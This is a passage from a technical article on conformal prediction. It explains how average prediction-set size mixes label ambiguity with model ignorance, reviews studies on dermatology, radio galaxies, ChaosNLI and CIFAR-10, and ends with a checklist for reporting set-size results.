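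Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, reach 1 − α coverage without a second split. They replace p-values with e-values, which are non-negative numbers whose expected value is at most 1. An average of e-values is still an e-value, even when they are strongly dependent, so averaging doesn't weaken the coverage guarantee. At α = 0.1, the method keeps roughly every answer whose score is less than ten times the average score. This threshold can be very lenient. If the score is −log p and the average is 0.5, any answer with a probability above 0.007 enters the set.

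These guarantees are relative to the combined expert opinion from step 1. If every doctor makes the same mistake about a patient, a set containing only that mistake counts as fully correct.

### Results on skin conditions

Stutz and colleagues tested the method on 1,949 dermatology cases with 419 possible conditions. Each case had up to six photos and ranked diagnoses from several dermatologists. They set the target coverage at 73% because the classifier's top three answers included the voted label in 72.6% of cases.

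With the voted labels, ordinary LAC reached its coverage target for the voted label but covered only 62% of expert opinion. Monte Carlo conformal prediction with ten draws per case raised aggregated coverage to 73%, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. The average set size rose from 2.66 to 4.57. Coverage of the voted label rose about as much as aggregated coverage, so the gap between them remained.

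The average set size grew by 72%, although the classifier and the photos were the same in both cases. Someone comparing two models, one with a cut-off set on votes and the other on sampled opinions, could easily mistake this effect for a difference in the models' uncertainty.

The method doesn't make set size better at detecting ambiguous cases, though. Drawing labels changes only the probability threshold, which is the same for every input, so the resulting sets are essentially those ordinary LAC would produce at a smaller α. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.90 on a disputed photo, and gives three answers 0.30 each on a clear photo. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.25 adds three answers to the clear photo's set and none to the disputed photo's. More disagreement in the held-out labels makes sets larger on average, but the model's probabilities still determine which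 inputs get large sets.

### Results on radio galaxies

*Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* applied the method to 1,256 images of galaxies that emit strong radio waves. Astronomers sort them into FRI galaxies, which fade towards the edges, FRII galaxies, which have bright spots near the edges, and hybrids with one side of each type. The researchers invited 14 astronomers to label the images, and eight did. Including the original labels, each image had an average of 4.7 labels.

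They drew 100 labels for each held-out image and used the largest of the 100 p-values instead of the average. This restores the 1 − α guarantee without a second split, but it makes the sets larger, because an answer enters the set if any one of the 100 rounds would include it.

Set sizes were very sensitive to the requested coverage. At 84%, almost every set had one answer, while at 85% many had two or three, and some went from one to three. The researchers chose 87%. They estimated that the actual coverage on the test images could be anywhere from 80% to 94% because there were so few held-out images.

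They then compared the sets with the predictions of a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each of its weights and makes many predictions per image. The entropy of those predictions is a common measure of total uncertainty. The researchers also tested a finer conformal measure, the coverage level at which an image's set grows from one answer to two. They subtracted this level from 1 so that higher values mean more uncertainty. The table gives Pearson correlations.

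| Conformal measure | Correlation with Bayesian entropy | Correlation with entropy of astronomers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Set size | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1 − coverage level at which a second answer enters | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The researchers conclude that conformal prediction and Bayesian entropy capture fundamentally different aspects of uncertainty, and that the coverage guarantee makes set size reflect label ambiguity. The evidence is thin. The test set was an eighth of the data, or about 157 images, so a correlation of 0.15 has a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.30, and one of 0.30 from about 0.15 to 0.44. The Bayesian network was also a different model from the one that produced the sets, so the two measures could disagree just because the models did. And the guarantee applies only to average coverage; it doesn't require more ambiguous galaxies to get larger sets.

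The researchers have better support for their conclusion that the difficulty of collecting suitable labels severely limits the method's usefulness. Several astronomers said that they chose FRII whenever an image was too blurred to classify. Some of the most ambiguous galaxies may therefore have near-unanimous labels, which would make the held-out examples look clearer than they are and the prediction sets too small. The researchers suggest asking annotators how confident they are and collecting more labels per image, but they note that the shortage of expert time was the main reason for automating the classification.

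## Separating ambiguity from ignorance and reporting the result

One recorded answer per question isn't enough to separate ambiguity from ignorance, as the synonym and capital tasks showed. Of the ways to get the extra information, listing acceptable answers for a few hundred questions takes the fewest resources. Collecting many labels for each question takes more, and retraining the model on every test input usually takes the most.

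### Counting acceptable answers

The first method splits the contents of each prediction set into acceptable and unacceptable answers:

1. Draw a random sample of test questions, for example 200.
2. Ask two people to mark every option as acceptable or unacceptable, without showing them the model's sets, and settle their disagreements.
3. Build the prediction sets as usual.
4. Count the acceptable and unacceptable answers in each set, and average both counts over the sample.

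The two averages add up to the average set size. If every question has exactly one acceptable answer, the first average is the coverage and the second is the average number of wrong answers per set, as in the earlier identity.

Suppose two models both average 2.4 answers per set on the same 200 questions, and the questions have 1.8 acceptable options on average.

| Average per question | Model A | Model B |
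|---|---|---|
| Set size | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Acceptable answers in the set | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Unacceptable answers in the set | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Acceptable answers left out | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The models are equally uncertain by average set size, but model B's sets contain 260 wrong answers over the whole sample, compared with 160 for model A, and leave out more of the good answers. Much of model A's set size comes from questions with several good answers, while model B has more trouble telling good answers from wrong ones.

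The counts also separate the two tasks that had identical sets. Each set has two acceptable answers and no unacceptable ones on the synonym task, but one of each on the capital task.

A sample of 200 is large enough to detect differences of this size. The models' averages differ by 0.5 unacceptable answers per set. If the number of unacceptable answers per set has a standard deviation of 0.9, each average has a standard error of about 0.06. With four options and two judges, the sample requires 1,600 judgments, which would take under five hours at ten seconds each.

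Ambiguity, as well as ignorance, can raise the unacceptable count, because ambiguous questions can lower the probability threshold for every question. In the earlier example with easy, medium and ambiguous questions, adding the ambiguous ones raised the average set size from 1.00 to 1.55. Those 1.55 answers consist of 1.25 acceptable and 0.30 unacceptable ones. All the unacceptable answers are in the sets for medium questions, where the model's top answer is always right, and they were included only because the ambiguous questions lowered the threshold.

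A model can also get an unacceptable count of zero because its prediction set is too narrow. For the question about the fire triangle, a model that gives "heat" a probability of 0.95 returns one acceptable answer and no wrong ones, but it leaves out fuel and oxygen. This omission matters only to someone who needs more than one correct answer. The table therefore has a row for acceptable answers left out.

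The same judgments show what share of sets contain at least one acceptable answer. This share can be well above the coverage, since coverage counts a set with only "fast" as a miss whenever the recorded answer is "rapid".

Nobody can list every acceptable free-text answer in advance, so the judges can instead mark the answers that appear in the sets, after someone has grouped them by meaning and hidden which model each came from. This still gives the first two counts, but not the number of acceptable answers left out.

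### Comparing questions on which people agree and disagree

If a test already has several labels per question, no new judgments are necessary. The evaluator can report average set size separately for questions on which the annotators agreed and questions on which they didn't. Two models with the same overall average might look like this:

| Model | Size where annotators agree (70% of questions) | Size where they disagree (30%) | Average size |
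|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| D | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Questions on which annotators agree usually have little ambiguity, so extra answers in a prediction set mostly reflect ignorance. Model D is therefore the more ignorant of the two on those questions. Its smaller sets on the disputed questions aren't necessarily better, because they may omit answers that many annotators chose.

A report has to give the coverage next to each set size. With one cut-off for the whole test, coverage can be far below the target on disputed questions, as in the earlier example, where it was 50%. A separate cut-off for each group restores 90% coverage in both and stops the disputed questions from enlarging the sets for the clear ones. Separate cut-offs work only in an evaluation, because nobody knows in advance whether people would agree about a new question.

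The grouping can follow Zargarbashi and colleagues, although they used it to test other uncertainty measures. They divided 1,000 CIFAR-10 images into four groups by the entropy of about 51 human labels per image: zero, above zero but below 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.5, and 0.5 or more. An image with a single stray label goes into the second group, which separates labeling mistakes from real disagreement.

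With few annotators, many ambiguous questions look clear. If 80% of people would choose one label and 20% another, five annotators will all agree about 33% of the time, but 50 almost never will. Annotators can also agree because they share a habit, like the astronomers who labelled every blurred galaxy FRII, or disagree because they don't know the answer.

### Predicting a set of distributions

A credal set contains every probability distribution over the answers that could plausibly be the true one under the method. It can express doubt about the probabilities themselves, which a single distribution can't.

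In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) explain how to read a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over the possible labels. A larger set means more ignorance, because more distributions are still possible. A set closer to the uniform distribution means more ambiguity. If the set contains only one distribution, no ignorance is left, and any remaining uncertainty is ambiguity.

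They build these sets with conformal prediction, using entire distributions in place of single answers:

1. Collect many labels for each example and turn them into a distribution, such as 60% "entailment", 30% "neutral" and 10% "contradiction".
2. Train a model to predict these distributions.
3. For each held-out example, measure the distance between the predicted distribution and the annotators' distribution.
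4. Take the usual position in the sorted distances as the cut-off.
5. For a new input, keep every distribution whose distance from the prediction is below the cut-off.

One of their distances is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. With a cut-off of 0.15 and a prediction of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the set includes the distribution (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), which is 0.10 away, and excludes (0.50, 0.50, 0), which is 0.25 away.

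The sets contain the annotators' distribution for a new input at least 1 − α of the time. A finite number of annotators can only estimate the true distribution, so extending the guarantee to it requires an extra assumption about how large the errors in that estimate are. In simulations with 1, 5, 10 or 100 labels per example, the sets nearly always reached the target for the true distribution, but the cut-off was larger when there were fewer labels, so collecting too few labels exaggerates the model's ignorance.

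To turn a set into numbers, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier use the lowest and highest entropy of any distribution in it. The lowest counts as ambiguity, the highest as total uncertainty, and the difference as ignorance. With two labels and a total variation cut-off of 0.10, this gives:

| Predicted probability of the first label | Range in the set | Ambiguity (bits) | Ignorance (bits) | Total (bits) |
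|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The ranges are equally wide, but the measured ignorance is six times as large in the second row. Entropy changes quickly near certainty and slowly near an even split, so the measure depends partly on where the set lies. The researchers noticed this effect in their own results, where distances like this one gave low ignorance only together with high ambiguity.

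Their alternative model predicts how plausible each distribution is, so its sets can be wide for some inputs and narrow for others. They tested both kinds of model on 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a collection of examples chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Average coverage met or exceeded the target for every distance they tried. For one pair at α = 0.2, the four distance-based sets contained 26% to 34% of all possible distributions, while the alternative model's set contained 8%.

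The evidence that the numbers separate ambiguity from ignorance is mostly visual. When measured ignorance is low, measured ambiguity should be close to the entropy of the annotators' labels, and the researchers checked this with scatter plots.

On CIFAR-10H, Javanmardi and colleagues used a network trained on single labels. They used the human labels only to set the cut-off and test the sets. For one image, the network gave "cat" a much higher probability than "dog", while people split almost evenly between the two. The set of distributions had a wide range of entropies, which counts as high ignorance. An ordinary prediction set might well contain only "cat".

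That example is less convincing than it looks. The set depends only on the network's probabilities and a shared cut-off, so an image that everyone agrees shows a cat would get the same set and the same measured ignorance if it had the same probabilities. The method indicates how far off the network's confident predictions may be, but it doesn't identify which images they are wrong about.

Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, also build sets of distributions with conformal methods and extend them to inputs whose true label is disputed. The entropy measure has a further weakness for such inputs, because the lowest entropy is zero if even one distribution in the set gives a single answer a probability of 1. The measured ambiguity is then zero and all the uncertainty counts as ignorance, however much the annotators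 disagree.

### From distributions back to answers

In their later work on optimal conformal prediction, Javanmardi and colleagues turn a set of distributions into a set of answers. They include each answer k with a probability bₖ and choose these probabilities to make the expected size as small as possible:

minimise b₁ + … + b_K, subject to b₁π₁ + … + b_Kπ_K ≥ 1 − α for every distribution π in the set.

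If the set of candidate distributions contains the true one, the prediction set reaches the requested coverage on that particular input, which ordinary conformal prediction can't guarantee. Reducing ignorance removes candidate distributions and the constraints they impose, so the expected size of the prediction set falls or stays the same.

This makes it possible to measure how many of the answers in a set are due to ignorance. Suppose α = 0.1 and two models answer the same question. If one model gives the two options probabilities of .95 and .05, and the other gives .05 and .95, a set needs an expected 1.8 answers to reach 90% coverage under both. Either distribution alone needs only 0.95, so about 0.85 answers come from not knowing which model is right. If both models instead give .50 and .50, the expected size is again 1.8, but each distribution alone also needs 1.8, so none of that size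 comes from disagreement between the models.

The accuracy of the calculation depends on the quality of the set of distributions. Javanmardi and colleagues tested sets built from the predictions of several networks on three datasets with many labels per input, including QualityMRI, a collection of medical scans with two classes. They compared three versions: one without a fitted threshold, one with a threshold fitted to the annotators' distributions so that at least 90% of inputs would reach 90% coverage, and one with a threshold fitted in the same way to single labels.

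| Version | CIFAR-10: inputs with 90% coverage, size | ChaosNLI: inputs with 90% coverage, size | QualityMRI: inputs with 90% coverage, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fitted threshold | 52%, 1.09 | 61%, 2.00 | 33%, 1.36 |
| Fitted to annotators' distributions | 90%, 1.45 | 91%, 2.40 | 94%, 1.93 |
| Fitted to single labels | 52%, 1.09 | 90%, 2.35 | 77%, 1.81 |

Without a fitted threshold, coverage on CIFAR-10 averaged 90%, but only about half the images reached 90% individually. The networks agreed with each other too often, so the spread of their predictions was too small to reflect how wrong they could be. Fitting the threshold to the annotators' distributions fixed this, but the sets then contained, on average, 2.40 of the three possible answers on ChaosNLI and 1.93 of the two on QualityMRI.

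Sets based on total variation have the opposite problem. When Javanmardi and colleagues required them to contain the annotators' distribution for 90% of CIFAR-10 images, the average prediction set had 6.55 of the ten classes, compared with 1.72 at 80% and 1.18 at 70%. The likely reason is that all images share the same distance. Even when the network is completely certain about an image, a distance of 0.26 allows 26% of the probability to move to any of the other nine classes. To reach 90% coverage whichever class receives that probability, the prediction set must include each of the nine about 62% of the time, which brings its average size to roughly 6.5 classes. A few images on which people and the network disagree strongly can therefore enlarge the sets for all the others.

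### Retraining on the test input

If a model has seen few similar examples, training it on one more input labeled "cat" sharply raises its probability for "cat", and the same would have happened with "dog". But if it has seen thousands of similar inputs, one more hardly changes its predictions. Zargarbashi and colleagues use this difference to measure ignorance.

One way to separate ambiguity from ignorance uses full conformal prediction, an older version of the method that takes more computation. Split conformal prediction trains the model once. Full conformal prediction adds the test input to the training data with each candidate label in turn, retrains, and keeps the label if its new score passes the new cut-off. When data are scarce, retraining with a wrong label can raise that label's probability enough for it to enter the set. In one simulation, retraining raised a wrong label's probability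 by at most 0.13 where there were many examples near the test input. Where there were none, it raised each candidate label's probability by 0.3 to 0.4, and all the labels entered the set.

The researchers call the rise in a label's probability "formability". For an input x and a label c, let w be the model's probability for c before retraining and Φ the rise after retraining on x with the label c. Their main lemma is

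variance of the probability of c = w × Φ.

Many settings of a model's parameters fit the training data about equally well, and Bayesian training weights each setting by how well it fits and how plausible it was beforehand. The variance here measures how much the probability of c differs between these settings, and w is the weighted average of that probability.

Let p be the probability that one setting gives to c. Training on the label c multiplies that setting's weight by p/w, so settings that predicted the label better gain weight. The new average probability is the old average of p² divided by w. Subtracting w, the old average probability, gives Φ = (average of p² − w²)/w, where the numerator is the variance of p.

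The lemma distinguishes the capital and synonym tasks by how much a new label changes the model's probabilities, which are the same for both tasks before retraining. Suppose two parameter settings have equal weight. For the capital question, one gives the first city a probability of 0.90 and the other gives it 0.10, so the average is 0.50. After training on the first city as the label, the weights become 0.90 and 0.10, and the average rises to 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82. Φ is therefore 0.32, and the variance is 0.50 × 0.32 = 0.16. For the synonym question, both settings give each word 0.50. Training on one word leaves the weights unchanged, so Φ and the variance are zero.

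In the earlier simulation, where clusters of points moved towards a test point, the average entropy of the model's probabilities stayed between 0.82 and 0.92 of its maximum, while the variance, summed over the labels, fell from 0.276 to 0.061 as more examples came close. The researchers also moved the test point from the middle of three clusters through one of them and far out the other side. Entropy was 0.92 at the start, where the classes mix, and 0.99 at the end, where the true class is certain but the model has no data. The variance rose from 0.17 to 0.37, so it distinguished the two places, though not by a wide margin.

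On real data, Zargarbashi and colleagues tested whether inputs with a high variance were misclassified more often. The variance performed close to the best existing measures on images and on graphs of linked documents, including within each group of CIFAR-10 images on which people disagreed to a similar degree. On multiple-choice questions for language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the entropy of the model's probabilities worked better than the variance. The difference in size between full and split conformal sets did poorly on all three kinds of data, because counting labels discards how far each one moved.

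Error detection is an indirect test of whether a method isolates ignorance, because models also make errors on ambiguous inputs. A measure of total uncertainty could detect errors just as well or better. The tests within groups of similar disagreement are more relevant, but the simulations provide the clearest evidence that the method separates ambiguity from ignorance.

Variance also differs from ignorance when ignorance is defined as the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If every plausible parameter setting assigns a probability of 0.95 to the wrong capital, the variance is zero but the gap is large. Retraining therefore reveals inputs on which the model has little information, but not those on which it has learned something false.

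The method retrains the model once for every candidate label of every test input. That means 4,000 retrainings for 1,000 four-option questions, and a million for 1,000 images with 1,000 possible classes. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduced the computation for images by retraining only a small network on top of a large fixed one. For language models, they approximated each retraining with a single update to a small set of added weights, which may explain the weaker results. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

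### Using p-values at every error rate

Set size discards information even as a measure of total uncertainty. Chau and colleagues point out that with K possible answers, the size at a single α can take at most K + 1 values. A four-option test therefore allows at most five sizes, so many questions tie.

They propose to use the p-values of all the answers instead. As in Monte Carlo conformal prediction, an answer's p-value is roughly the share of held-out scores at or above its own, and the prediction set at error rate α consists of the answers whose p-values are above α. The list of p-values therefore determines the set at every α. Two inputs can have the same set at one α and quite different lists:

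| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| p-values | .90, .04, .03, .01 | .90, .09, .08, .07 |
| Set size at α = 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Set size at α = 0.05 | 1 | 4 |
| Second-largest p-value | .04 | .09 |
| Sum of p-values without the largest | .08 | .24 |
| Average log₂ of set size over all α | .06 | .17 |

The second-largest p-value is the error rate below which the prediction set has more than one answer. The sum of all the p-values except the largest is the average number of answers beyond the first, over all error rates from 0 to 1. The average logarithm of the set size gives each additional answer less weight than the one before. An empty set counts as having one answer in this average, as it does when Chau and colleagues raise the largest p-value to 1.

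None of these summaries requires choosing α. This is useful for strong models because nearly all their prediction sets at α = 0.1 contain only one answer.

Chau and colleagues tested the summaries on two jobs. In abstention, the model declines to answer the most uncertain inputs, and the score is its average accuracy on the rest as the share it declines goes from 0 to 90%. In shift detection, a network trained on CIFAR-10 sees a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. The score is the chance that an unfamiliar image has the higher uncertainty, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results with LAC, in percent:

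| Uncertainty measure | Abstention, Caltech-101 | Abstention, ImageNetV2 | Shift to CIFAR-100 | Shift to Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set size, α = 0.01 | 95.96 | 82.86 | 82.80 | 95.43 |
| Set size, α = 0.05 | 94.57 | 86.45 | 53.87 | 55.05 |
| Set size, α = 0.10 | 91.38 | 87.06 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Second-largest p-value | 97.69 | 86.17 | 85.35 | 92.81 |
| Sum without the largest | 97.56 | 82.36 | 86.08 | 96.71 |
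| Average log₂ of set size | 97.82 | 88.07 | 86.24 | 95.72 |
| 1 − probability of the top answer | 96.73 | 86.88 | 85.51 | 94.08 |

The scores of exactly 50% occur when every set has one answer, so all the images tie. The best α is 0.01 for Caltech-101 and 0.10 for ImageNetV2. Unlike the two simpler summaries, the average logarithm beats set size at all three error rates in every column. On ImageNetV2, which has 1,000 classes, the plain sum does worse than any of the set sizes, probably because hundreds of improbable classes add to it.

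The advantage over the model's own probabilities is smaller and less reliable. Under LAC, the second-largest p-value ranks inputs almost exactly as the second-largest probability does. Chau and colleagues found that under APS and two related rules, the probability of the top answer worked better for deciding when to abstain than every p-value summary in all seven settings they tried.

P-values don't separate ambiguity from ignorance either. In the synonym and capital tasks, every held-out score is the same, so both options have a p-value of 1 on every question. With n held-out examples, the second-largest p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1), even for a perfect model. This minimum approaches zero as n grows, but in simulations by Chau and colleagues, the second-largest p-value stayed above zero when the labels were ambiguous and went to zero only when each input had one possible label.

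A list of p-values also defines a set of probability distributions, in which no group of answers may have more probability than the largest p-value in that group. Once the largest p-value in the whole list is raised to 1, the set always includes the distribution that puts all the probability on the top answer, so the lowest entropy in the set is zero. Using this lowest entropy to measure ambiguity would classify the synonym task as pure ignorance, when it is pure ambiguity.

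The radio galaxy study already included the second-largest p-value, described there as 1 minus the coverage level at which a second answer enters the set. This value tracked the astronomers' disagreement no better than set size did.

### What to report

A report of average set size should state:

- the scoring rule, including which version of APS, and the temperature
- α, the achieved coverage and the model's accuracy
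- the number of options, how many of them can be correct, and the average size that guessing would give
- the number of held-out and test examples, and whether both come from the same task
- the share of empty sets and whether they count as 0 or 1
- a 95% interval for the average, or for the difference when comparing models
- whether the recorded answers come from one person, a vote or several sampled opinions
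- the acceptable and unacceptable answers per set on a sample of questions, or size and coverage separately for questions on which annotators agree and disagree.

The report for model A could read: "We used LAC at temperature 1 with α = 0.1. Each question had four options and one recorded answer from a single annotator, and the guessing size was 3.6. We used 1,000 held-out and 1,000 test questions from the same exam. Accuracy was 48%, coverage was 90.4%, and the average set size was 2.4 (95% interval 2.3 to 2.5), with no empty sets. On 200 sampled questions, the sets contained an average of 1.6 acceptable and 0.8 unacceptable answers and left out an average of 0.2 acceptable answers."
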